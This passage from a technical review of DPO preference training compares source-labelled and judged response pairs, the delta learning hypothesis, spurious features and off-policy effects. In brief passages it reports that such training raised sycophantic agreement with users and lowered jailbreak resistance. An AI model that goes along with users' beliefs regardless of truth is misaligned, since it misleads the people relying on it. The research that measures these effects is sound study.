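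A judge's own preferences can also reach the trained model through pairs that hardly mention them. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) studies which brands language models recommend. One model was trained with DPO on preference pairs built from GPT-4o's ratings of responses from 22 other models. This training moved the model's choice of brand 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourite, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 to 14. Yet in 260,000 preference pairs for a related model, only a handful of responses mentioned the brands in question. A search for visible features, like the one for length and formatting in the safety data, can miss whatever transmits such a preference.

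### Planting an irrelevant feature

Responses from different sources differ in many ways at once, but researchers can avoid this problem by adding an irrelevant feature themselves. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), using maths problems, questions about documents, and writing tasks with strict rules. In some datasets, they gave correct answers a particular word or a date that incorrect answers lacked. In others, they restricted the chosen answers to a narrow range. Each pattern affected either 10 or 90 per cent of the pairs.

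If the planted word says nothing about the label in the remaining pairs, guessing from the word alone is right 55 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. Shuieh and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on each dataset and tested them on ordinary questions. They also tried supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen responses. These are some of the average accuracies:

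| Task and planted pattern | DPO, 10% of pairs | DPO, 90% of pairs | Fine-tuning, 10% | Fine-tuning, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, a particular word | 77.5% | 78.1% | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Maths, all answers from 1 to 5 | 78.7% | 77.9% | 53.8% | 64.3% |
| Documents, a date | 31.1% | 30.2% | 39.9% | 42.3% |
| Documents, always "no answer" | 30.9% | 28.4% | 46.5% | 10.8% |

Raising the share of affected pairs from 10 to 90 per cent did not reduce DPO's average accuracy by more than 3 points in any of the nine datasets. Taken at face value, this is evidence that an easy cue does not stop DPO from learning a better one.

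The test is not very demanding, though, because accuracy doesn't show whether the models started adding the planted word. An answer can be correct and still include an unnecessary date. In most of the datasets, correctness also predicted the labels, so the models could learn both correctness and the planted pattern. DPO may also have changed the models very little on the document questions, since its average accuracy was close to 31 per cent for every pattern planted at the lower rate. One planted word is also a much narrower cue than the many small differences between two language models' writing.

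*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct intervention on such features. The method adds "ties" to the preference data. To make a tie, the researchers alter an irrelevant feature of a chosen response while keeping its substance, pair the altered version with the original, and toss a coin to decide which one to label as chosen. Averaged over both outcomes, the loss on a tie is 0.69 if the policy gives both versions the same reward and 1.13 if the rewards differ by 2, so training pushes the policy towards rewarding both equally.

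Moya and colleagues prove that well-chosen ties reduce a simple policy's reliance on irrelevant features, at least for small additions, and they also find reductions in language models. Constructing these ties requires a known way to change the feature without changing the substance. This is easy for a single habit such as bold text but much harder for the whole style of a source, as Sun and colleagues' paraphrasing test showed. No experiment on mixed-source pairs has yet removed the source's style in this way and shown that safety or benchmark scores recover.

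## Evidence that differences between sources teach quality

Training on source-labelled pairs has also clearly improved models, sometimes as much as training on judged pairs. The proposed explanation is that the stronger source writes better answers on average, and that a model can learn from this difference even when it already writes better than both sources.

### The delta learning hypothesis

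Geng and colleagues began with a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They removed every response by a model that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models, and trained two Llama models on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made both models worse, presumably because they were imitating weaker writers. DPO paired the same kind of chosen responses with worse ones, and it made both models better. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

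| Trained model | Before | Fine-tuning on chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

These were judged pairs, since GPT-4's scores decided the labels. But the hypothesis that Geng and colleagues drew from the result covers any pair with a gap in quality, or "delta", however it was labeled. Let $\mu(x,y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $y_c$ and $y_r$ be the chosen and rejected responses. The delta learning hypothesis holds that for some natural pairs with $\mu(x,y_c) > \mu(x,y_r)$, training on the pair makes the model's responses better than $y_c$. Under the hypothesis, this happens even though $y_c$ is no better than what the model can already write, so fine-tuning on $y_c$ alone doesn't help.

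This is a claim that such pairs exist. It doesn't promise that every strong source and weak source will supply them.

### Reversing the labels

In the next experiment, the source did determine the label. Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B answer 50,000 prompts, then used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, so that the 3B model's answers were chosen, the score fell to 63.2. Fine-tuning the 8B model only on its own answers lowered it to 62.7.

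Reversing the labels is a strong control because the two DPO runs used the same prompts and texts. Their opposite results suggest that it mattered which response was labeled as chosen. If DPO had helped only by exposing the model to more prompts or by moving it away from its starting point, both runs should have helped.

However, reversing the labels reverses style along with quality. A model that had learned only to write less like the 3B model would also have changed in opposite directions in the two runs. The reversed run was also at a disadvantage because it pushed the model away from its own text and towards another model's. A more revealing test would reverse only the pairs in which the 3B model gave the better answer, which would make the labels more accurate and weaken their link to source.

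The effects are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score on it has a standard error of about 1 point. The 8B model improved on seven of the eight benchmarks, which is some evidence that the gain is real, but half of its net gain came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as word limits.

### Two small models against a large pipeline

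The main experiment produced much larger gains. The developers of Tülu 3 had collected responses from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and had GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. They replaced the responses with new ones from two small models in one family and labelled the pairs by model size. The average covers 11 benchmarks, and the last column gives the average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training:

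| Training pairs | Average | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 79.1 |

The best source-labelled dataset beat the judged one by 0.4 points, which is best read as a tie. AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for 0.3 of those points, and Geng and colleagues reported the best of several random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers had done. The gain of 6.2 points over the starting model is far too large to come from choosing the best seed. It also isn't only a matter of chat style, since the average over the ten benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2 still rises by more than 4 points.

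Qwen2.5-3B's chosen responses in maths were better than the starting model's own, since it scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with the starting model's 31.2. GSM8K is a fairer test of the hypothesis. Llama-3.2-3B scores 75.7 there, just below the starting model, yet training on its answers raised the starting model's score by 5.5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B scores only 66.2, and training on its answers still raised the score by 3.8 points.

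A preference for long answers can't explain these gains, because the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones. They averaged 709 tokens against 777 in the best dataset, and 777 against 1,318 in the Qwen2.5-1.5B set. Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. A reader would call such repetition a fault, so here an easy cue also marked a real difference in quality. They also noticed that the 3B model sometimes worked through a problem where the 1.5B model gave only an answer. This habit is another easy cue to the source, but it also helps a model get the answer right.

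Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule. Changing a fifth of the labels therefore brought no overall benefit. Huang and Goyal had also compared the two kinds of label on identical texts, but in most of their tests source labels did worse than a judge's labels. In Geng and colleagues' test, training on GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer, which AlpacaEval 2 penalises, while the TruthfulQA score was 4.7 points higher. GPT-4o's preference for longer answers may have offset the value of its corrections.

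To test how much the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses matters, researchers built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap in ratings up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Models far apart in size probably differ more in style as well as quality, so if training mainly taught shortcuts based on style, the widest gaps should have done the most harm, but they did not.

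The two datasets that paired the 72B model with the 32B and 14B models did lower the score. Geng and colleagues found that DPO reduced the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses in these runs. They hypothesize that when both sources are much stronger than the model being trained, training pushes that model away from rejected answers that are better than its own.

The benchmark average leaves out jailbreak resistance, which fell sharply after training on the Qwen pair. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop to the size rule, which marked Qwen2.5-3B's answers as chosen even though that model is easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5-1.5B, scoring 57.6 for resistance against 71.1. This can explain only part of the drop, because training on the Llama-3.2 pair also lowered resistance by 8 points, and there the 3B model is harder to jailbreak than the 1B. Tülu 3's judged pairs, which used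 the same prompts, lowered resistance by 11 points.

### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and the correct label is 1 if $\theta^* \cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The student $\theta_0$ and two teachers, $\theta_c$ (chosen) and $\theta_r$ (rejected), are vectors that classify inputs by the same rule. A model's error rate is the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$, divided by 180 degrees. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so that the chosen teacher is more accurate.

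For each input, the student learns to prefer the chosen teacher's label $y_c$ to the rejected teacher's label $y_r$. The loss is $-\big(\log p(y_c \mid x) - \log p(y_r \mid x)\big)$, and each training step moves the student in the direction $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree therefore have no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the step points along

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

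The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. This length is positive however poor both teachers are, because it depends only on the difference between them.

The rest of $v$ is the difference between the teachers' errors. Let $e_v$ be this part, and let $e_0$ be the student's own error, meaning the part of its unit-length vector at right angles to $\theta^*$. With exact gradients, training helps at first if

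$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, so the right-hand side is close to zero if the teachers' errors are random. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

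The improvement can be small. Suppose the errors of all three models in this example are exactly at right angles. The useful part of $v$ then has length 0.28 and the useless part 1.25. Moving a student of length one along $v$ raises its accuracy from 80 per cent to at most 80.2 per cent. Moving about twice as far as that peak returns accuracy to 80 per cent, and continuing indefinitely lowers it towards 57 per cent, below either teacher. The theorem therefore covers training that stops early.

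The theorem's weakest assumption is that the teachers' errors are random. In the same example, a correlation of more than 0.16 between $e_0$ and $e_v$ makes training harmful from the first step. This would happen if the chosen teacher shared more of the student's mistakes than the rejected teacher did, which is plausible for language models trained on similar text. The answers in the theorem are also single bits, so they have no style. The theorem shows that random errors in source labels need not prevent learning, but it doesn't cover features that one source consistently uses more than the other.

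### Three headers against two

A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues supports both sides of the argument. They defined quality as the number of bold section headers in a response. They had Llama-3.2-3B answer prompts with an exact number of headers, then trained the same model on about 16,000 examples. Before training, it wrote an average of 5.9 headers when asked to include some:

| Training | Headers afterwards |
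|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on responses with three headers | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with nine headers | 24.6 |
| DPO, three headers chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headers chosen over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headers chosen over three | 6.1 |

This is the clearest example of the delta learning hypothesis. The model already wrote more than three headers per response, and training it to imitate responses with three reduced that number. Training it to prefer three headers to two raised the number almost fourteenfold. Pairs with equal numbers of headers had hardly any effect, so DPO alone did not cause the rise.

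But bold headers are also a typical feature of a source's style. The two instructions made one model act as two sources, and DPO exaggerated the feature that distinguished them. In a sample answer after training, nearly every word is in bold, which nobody would want outside this experiment. Producing 81 headers counts as a success only because of how the experiment defines quality.

The result goes further than the formula for DPO's optimum suggests, because neither source ever wrote 81 headers and the data therefore don't determine the reward for such a text. The model generalised from "three is better than two" to "more is better". It would presumably generalise in the same way from a consistent difference in hedging, flattery or emoji. However, every pair in this dataset differed in the same direction, and real sources are rarely so consistent about a single feature.

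### Source-labelled pairs in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 used the size rule in full-scale training. For their reasoning models, they paired responses from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, including the long reasoning before each answer. *Olmo 3* reports that further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The pattern matches Geng and colleagues' first experiment, though here the chosen responses came from a much stronger model.

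*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* describes another Olmo 3 mixture, with 125,000 source-labelled pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 pairs from multi-turn conversations. Training on the combined data can't show how much the source-labelled pairs contributed. In the chat and multi-turn data, the developers limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens, so they did not rely on the quality gap to outweigh every other cue.

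Sycophantic agreement is a model's tendency to go along with what a user believes, right or wrong. In the study of sycophancy, its rate more than doubled over the full DPO stage and remained high after reinforcement learning. The study also trained the 7B model on each half separately, and the source-labelled pairs led to a higher rate than the judged pairs. Pairs that raise benchmark scores can therefore also pass on an unwanted trait.

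*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained with DPO on Olmo 3's reasoning pairs. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, or experts. An ordinary DPO run made the model less accurate. The drop was caused by two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among the experts, which the developers had set up for the higher learning rates of earlier training. The top-ranked expert changed for 54 per cent of tokens during DPO with these mechanisms on, but for only 5 per cent with them off. Once they were off, DPO improved the quality of responses without harming reasoning. A poor result from source-labelled pairs can therefore come from the training set-up rather than the pairs.

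### Reasoning, and pairs of wrong answers

*Decomposing the Delta* tests the hypothesis on long reasoning by training an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths problems. In one dataset, a 7B model called s1 supplied the chosen responses and its 3B version the rejected ones, and nobody checked the answers. In another, both responses came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, and a checker made sure that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. DPO on the two datasets led to similar gains in maths, but fine-tuning on the 7B model's responses alone made the Nemotron model worse.

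They call the difference in ability between two sources the generator-level delta, and the difference in quality within a single pair the sample-level delta. To vary the generator-level delta, they kept the 3B model as the rejected source and tried six chosen sources, up to a Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. Maths scores hardly changed, but science and coding scores rose steadily as the chosen source got stronger.

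A language-model judge rated the reasoning in these responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities. As the chosen source improved, the average gap between chosen and rejected responses in step coherence (how well each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 to 2.08. Maths formatting can't easily explain the gains on subjects absent from the training data. The results still don't fully separate quality from other differences between sources, because the stronger chosen sources also differed more from the rejected source in other ways, and half of them belonged to the trained model's own family.

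The most surprising result is that the 8B model improved at maths even when both answers in each training pair were wrong. The researchers sampled responses to 3,500 problems from a single 4B Nemotron model and paired them in every combination of right and wrong. All four datasets raised the 8B model's maths score from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, including the one that preferred wrong answers to right ones. Right answers chosen over wrong ones did best, and wrong over wrong did worst. The paper concludes that most of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

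This conclusion seems too strong. Right answers probably come from better reasoning on average, so training the model to prefer wrong ones should have taught worse reasoning and lowered the score, as reversed labels did for Geng and colleagues. The score didn't fall, which suggests that some of the gain came from DPO itself, perhaps through changes in length or format, regardless of the labels. Training on randomly labelled pairs would show how much. The experiment also can't show what a difference between sources teaches, because one model wrote every response.

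Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which pairing two wrong answers makes more sense, because the chosen answer was measurably closer to the truth than the rejected one. Each pair therefore contained a known difference in quality.

### How often the larger model is right

In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the size rule against reference answers for seven pairs of sources. Three pairs answered school maths problems, and four answered questions that require several searches (the "agentic" task).

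| | Maths reasoning | Agentic search |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model's lead in correct answers | 6 to 8 points | 14 to 16 points |
| Size label agrees with the reference answer, where only one response is correct | 66% to 67% | 85% to 89% |

Only 18 to 24 per cent of response pairs had exactly one correct answer. In most of the others, both answers were wrong, so checking them against the reference answer can't determine which should have been chosen. In reasoning, a third of the labels that could be checked were wrong.

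DPO with these labels still improved both Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, whichever reasoning pair they were trained on. Qwen3-8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. All four agentic pairs also raised both models' average scores, by up to 3.6 points. These results fit the view that a modest average difference is enough, but they don't show whether the models learned from correctness or from something that accompanies it.

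The researchers introduced one cue into the agentic data by removing badly formatted responses from the chosen column but not from the rejected column. By the rule for case-control studies, filtering one column adds a reward for whatever the filter keeps, in this case correct formatting. In preliminary tests, however, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted outputs from 97 to 83 per cent. The share returned to 97 per cent when the researchers switched to ORPO, which combines preference training with fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

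An eighth pair came from ZeroSearch, a family of search models trained with a simulated search engine. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer the 7B model's responses over the 3B model's lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the two models had trained on simulated searches of different difficulty and so had learned different habits. They saw a similar failure with another family. Two models from the same family therefore do not necessarily differ mainly in quality.

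In the paper's analysis of search behaviour, Qwen3-8B initially verified information in 57 per cent of the MuSiQue questions examined and adapted its searches in 24 per cent. After training on a pair of Search-R1 models, verification fell to 5 per cent and adaptation rose to 89 per cent. After training on a pair of Qwen3 models, verification rose to 76 per cent and adaptation fell to 15 per cent. Both trained versions scored higher on average, but each had moved sharply towards one set of habits, and training on the Search-R1 pair had nearly eliminated verification, which is useful.

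Pooling data from different source pairs in a single training run did not help much. Qwen3-8B scored 74.9 when trained on all three reasoning datasets together, close to the average of the three separate runs (75.1). The researchers got better results by training a separate adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each dataset and then merging the adapters. The merged model scored 79.3 in reasoning, 2.1 points above the best single pair, and 58.0 in agentic search, 4.3 points above the best single pair. They attribute the gains to complementary abilities. Another possibility, based on the logistic-regression proof, is that the merged updates reinforce the improvement they share, while source habits that point in different directions partly cancel.

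### Why the results disagree

Curci and colleagues, by contrast, found that single pairs of sources gave almost no improvement. Both groups took the two sources in a pair from one family, and one of Curci and colleagues' pairs was Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which the Olmo 3 developers also used. So neither the use of a single family nor the choice of generators alone can explain the disagreement.

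The benchmarks don't explain it either. Geng and colleagues included AlpacaEval 2, which has no counterpart in the other study, but the results also diverge on tests that both groups used (Curci and colleagues took a 500-problem subset of MATH). The table gives changes in points for models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only:

| Trained model | Pairs | IFEval | TruthfulQA | MATH | GSM8K |
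|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | +7.3 | +10.9 | +11.4 | +7.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Qwen2.5-3B over 1.5B | +5.0 | +7.7 | +4.7 | +7.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Judged | +5.8 | +7.4 | +5.0 | +9.6 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | Average of five source-labelled sets | −0.3 | +0.3 | −1.1 | +0.5 |
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | Judged | +7.8 | +4.5 | +0.6 | +6.3 |

Prompts are an unlikely cause. The prompts in the second row come from the OLMo 2 preference data for the 7B model, and Curci and colleagues used prompts from the preference data for the 1B model.

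The trained models are a better candidate for explaining the different results. Geng and colleagues' largest gains, 5.0 and 6.2 points on average, came from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no earlier preference training. Their Llama models, which were finished chat models, gained 1.2 points or less. Curci and colleagues did not test the combination that worked best for Geng and colleagues. Their three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were all chat or instruction-tuned releases, and their one model taken straight from supervised fine-tuning had only 1 billion parameters. Model size and earlier training don't explain everything, though, since Sun, Zhang and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B, a finished chat model, by up to 4.7 points.

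The strength of the sources relative to the trained model may also matter. Geng and colleagues saw harm when both sources were far stronger than the model they trained. Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B are both far stronger than a 1B model, and using the first for chosen responses and the second for rejected ones lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's average by 0.5 points. The pairs whose rejected responses came from Qwen3-0.6B don't meet this condition.

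Although their results differed, both groups used the length-normalised DPO loss, the same two values of $\beta$ and overlapping ranges of learning rates. But Curci and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs, while Geng and colleagues used at least 3,125 steps of 32 pairs in their main experiments. At an equally low learning rate, the run with fewer steps may have changed the model less. The damage that Curci and colleagues saw at higher rates is not necessarily a sign of shortcuts, because the logistic-regression proof also predicts damage from training too far on a useful difference.

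The responses differed too. Curci and colleagues discarded any response that reached the length limit, which would have removed the endless repetition that Geng and colleagues noticed in their smallest models' answers. If that repetition accounted for much of the quality gap, removing it would leave the model less to learn from. Curci and colleagues also switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, whereas the Olmo 3 developers trained their reasoning models on full reasoning text.

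The groups varied three of these possible causes within their own studies (the sources, the prompts and the trained models), but neither ran the other's recipe. Swapping the data, by training OLMo2-1B-SFT on Geng and colleagues' Qwen2.5 pairs and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' Qwen3 pairs, would show whether the disagreement comes from the trained model or the data. Repeating both runs with the two step counts would test the effect of the training schedule.

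## Separating mixed sources from off-policy data

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the safest models were trained on pairs of their own responses. This could be because both responses in a pair came from the same source, so source style couldn't predict the label, or because both were on-policy. Researchers who swap in another model's responses usually change both properties.

How to build a dataset depends on whether source style or off-policy text causes the harm. Taking both responses from any one model avoids the first problem, but avoiding the second requires responses from the policy itself, which no downloaded dataset can supply.

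### Four combinations and two explanations

The policy can write both responses, one or neither. If it writes neither, they can come from one other model or from two. The table shows where each explanation predicts harm when the responses are equally good:

| Who wrote the two responses | What decides the label | If source style does the harm | If off-policy text does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
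| The policy wrote both | A judge | No harm | No harm |
| One other model wrote both | A judge | No harm | Harm |
| The policy and another model | A judge | Little harm | Some harm |
| Two other models | A judge | Little harm | Harm |
| The policy and another model | The source | Harm | Some harm |
| Two other models | The source | Harm | Harm |

The clearest test uses pairs in which one model other than the policy wrote both responses and a judge picked the better one. If source style causes the harm, these pairs should work as well as pairs of the policy's own responses. If off-policy text causes it, they should work no better than judged pairs from two other models. Many studies use pairs from two other models labelled by source, but these can't be used to separate the explanations because both predict harm. Such pairs don't always cause harm, since Geng and colleagues got their largest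 gains from them.

### How off-policy pairs can hurt without a shortcut

In a simplified policy, each possible answer to a prompt has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to that logit. The DPO loss depends on $\log \pi(y_c) - \log \pi(y_r)$, in which the normalising constant cancels. A training step therefore raises the logit of the chosen answer, lowers that of the rejected answer by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged.

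The next table shows the effect of moving each of the two logits by 1. An answer typical of the policy starts with a probability of 30 per cent, and one typical of another model starts with 0.1 per cent:

| Chosen answer by | Rejected answer by | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy | The policy | 30% → 62% | 30% → 8% | 40% → 30% |
| The policy | Another model | 30% → 54% | 0.1% → 0.02% | 70% → 46% |
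| Another model | The policy | 0.1% → 0.3% | 30% → 14% | 70% → 86% |
| Another model | Another model | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 0.04% | 99.8% → 99.7% |

When another model wrote both answers, the policy learns to rank two texts that it would almost never write, and its behaviour hardly changes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* supports this with a theorem that a training step doesn't change the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. Strictly, in the theorem's simplified policy, the response's logit stays fixed, but its probability can still change because all the probabilities must sum to one. Real models use the same weights for every text, so what the policy learns from off-policy pairs can carry over to its own responses, and off-policy training depends on this.

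When another model's answer is chosen over the policy's own, nearly 99 per cent of the probability taken from the rejected answer goes to answers in neither the chosen nor the rejected column. This is harmless if those answers are good, but the pair contains no information about them.

The chosen response always gains probability in the simplified policy, but it can lose probability in a real model. Lowering the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and that of the rejected response by 15 gives the same DPO loss as raising the chosen response's by 5 and lowering the rejected response's by 5. Two responses to one prompt share many words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's.

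*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning. The paper found catastrophic cases even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. Source style can't explain those cases, because a model can only learn a style shortcut from a pattern that repeats across pairs. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed experimentally that when both responses lose probability, responses outside the dataset gain it.

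Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, traced the process in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as the probability of the rejected ones approached zero, while the unseen responses became more likely. The effect was mildest when both the chosen and rejected responses started out likely, as on-policy responses do. But the network was trained on the same data up to 2,000 times, whereas DPO training usually makes only one pass.

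They attribute the effect to the gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability, which is larger than the gradient for the chosen response by a factor of $\pi(y_c)/\pi(y_r)$. This factor grows without limit as the rejected response becomes unlikely. But the imbalance depends on taking gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients are always equal and opposite, and both approach zero once the policy orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the effect than the derivation is.

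### The 2024 comparisons of training methods

Research on this question in 2024 mostly compared training methods. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classified methods by whether they sample new responses from the policy during training and whether they lower the probability of some responses. DPO does only the second, and fine-tuning on chosen responses does neither. Methods that use at least one of these techniques generally did better than those that use neither, in both simple decision problems and full-scale language models.

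The on-policy methods used a reward model trained on the same preference data as the other methods, so their advantage did not come from extra human judgements. Tajwar and colleagues found that sampling from the policy helps most when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. If it already writes them often, fine-tuning on a fixed dataset can be enough. But when a policy generates all its own training text, that text also comes from a single source, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of mixing sources.

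*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. It proved that every policy that is optimal for PPO also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not optimal for PPO. For example, suppose the reference model gives answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 per cent, and the data compare only $a$ with $b$. A policy that gives them probabilities of 81, 9 and 10 per cent has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 9, 1 and 90 per cent, because $a$ is nine times as likely as $b$ in both.

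PPO's drift penalty covers every answer the policy writes, so it would discourage the jump to 90 per cent for $c$. But narrow data can also affect PPO, because its reward model may overrate kinds of answers missing from its training data.

### Holding quality constant

Replacing one model's responses with another's also changes how good they are. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures how much this matters. The researchers built six versions of UltraFeedback, using a reward model's scores to control the quality of the chosen responses and their lead over the rejected ones. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each version. Its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate had been 12.7 per cent:

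| Average score of chosen responses | Average lead over rejected responses | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

The win rate rises with the quality of the chosen responses. With the same chosen responses, widening their lead over the rejected ones by 3.17 added only 0.8 points. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the lead stayed about the same, but the rejected responses were also better. In two other versions, the rejected responses had almost identical average scores (−8.07 and −8.08), and the win rate was still 7.9 points higher with the better chosen responses. Higher-scoring responses may also come from different models, so the mix of sources could have changed along with quality.

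The same researchers added on-policy rejected responses to otherwise off-policy data. With good chosen responses, making 10 per cent of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent, and making 20 per cent on-policy raised it to 39.2 per cent. With poor chosen responses, the win rate rose by about 2 points at either share, which did not make up for the poor quality of those responses. Accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly, but the TruthfulQA score fell by about 2 points when the chosen responses were good.

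*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) varied response quality in pairs that the policy wrote itself, so style differences between sources could not affect the results. A reward model scored many samples per prompt, and the researchers trained four models on 21 pairings of reward levels. In most cases, the best pairing was a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean reward and a rejected response two standard deviations below it.

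The common practice of rejecting the worst sample did less well. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 samples lies about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean on average, and drawing more samples pushes it lower. Such extreme responses may be so plainly broken that the policy learns little from rejecting them. Pairs with very small reward gaps also gave poor results, so the gap does matter when it is small enough. No pairing made a model worse than it was before DPO.

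### What the experiments say about each combination

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues ran one of the few tests of judged pairs in which both responses come from a single model other than the one being trained. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on three sets of pairs: one with responses from Zephyr itself, one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and one from UltraFeedback's pool of models. All three sets used the same prompts, and the same small preference model labelled them.

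He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, come closest to testing mixed-source pairs that include the policy's own text. For each prompt, they collected four responses from the policy (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) and four from other models, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored them. They used the scores to build preference sets with the same distribution of score gaps, drawing both responses from the policy, both from other models, or one from each. In one further set, the policy always supplied the chosen response, and in another it always supplied the rejected one.

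Yan and colleagues tested the four combinations of on-policy and off-policy chosen and rejected responses on maths problems with two Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy pairs, GPT-4 picked the best and worst of eight responses. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and a small Qwen model wrote the off-policy rejected ones.

The table adds Huang and Goyal's Llama 2 results. It gives changes in points from the starting model, except for He and colleagues, where it gives the difference from their judged pairs with one response by the policy. A dash marks a combination that the study did not test:

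| Who wrote the responses | Label | Huang and Goyal | Sun, Li and colleagues | He and colleagues | Yan and colleagues, 13B / 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy wrote both | Judge | +9.8 | +5.6 | −2.6 | +4.9 / +3.0 |
| One other model wrote both | Judge | +2.9, +3.3 | +5.4 | – | – |
| The policy and another model | Judge | – | – | 0 | – |
| Two other models | Judge | +1.5, +3.6 | +12.7 | −1.4 | – |
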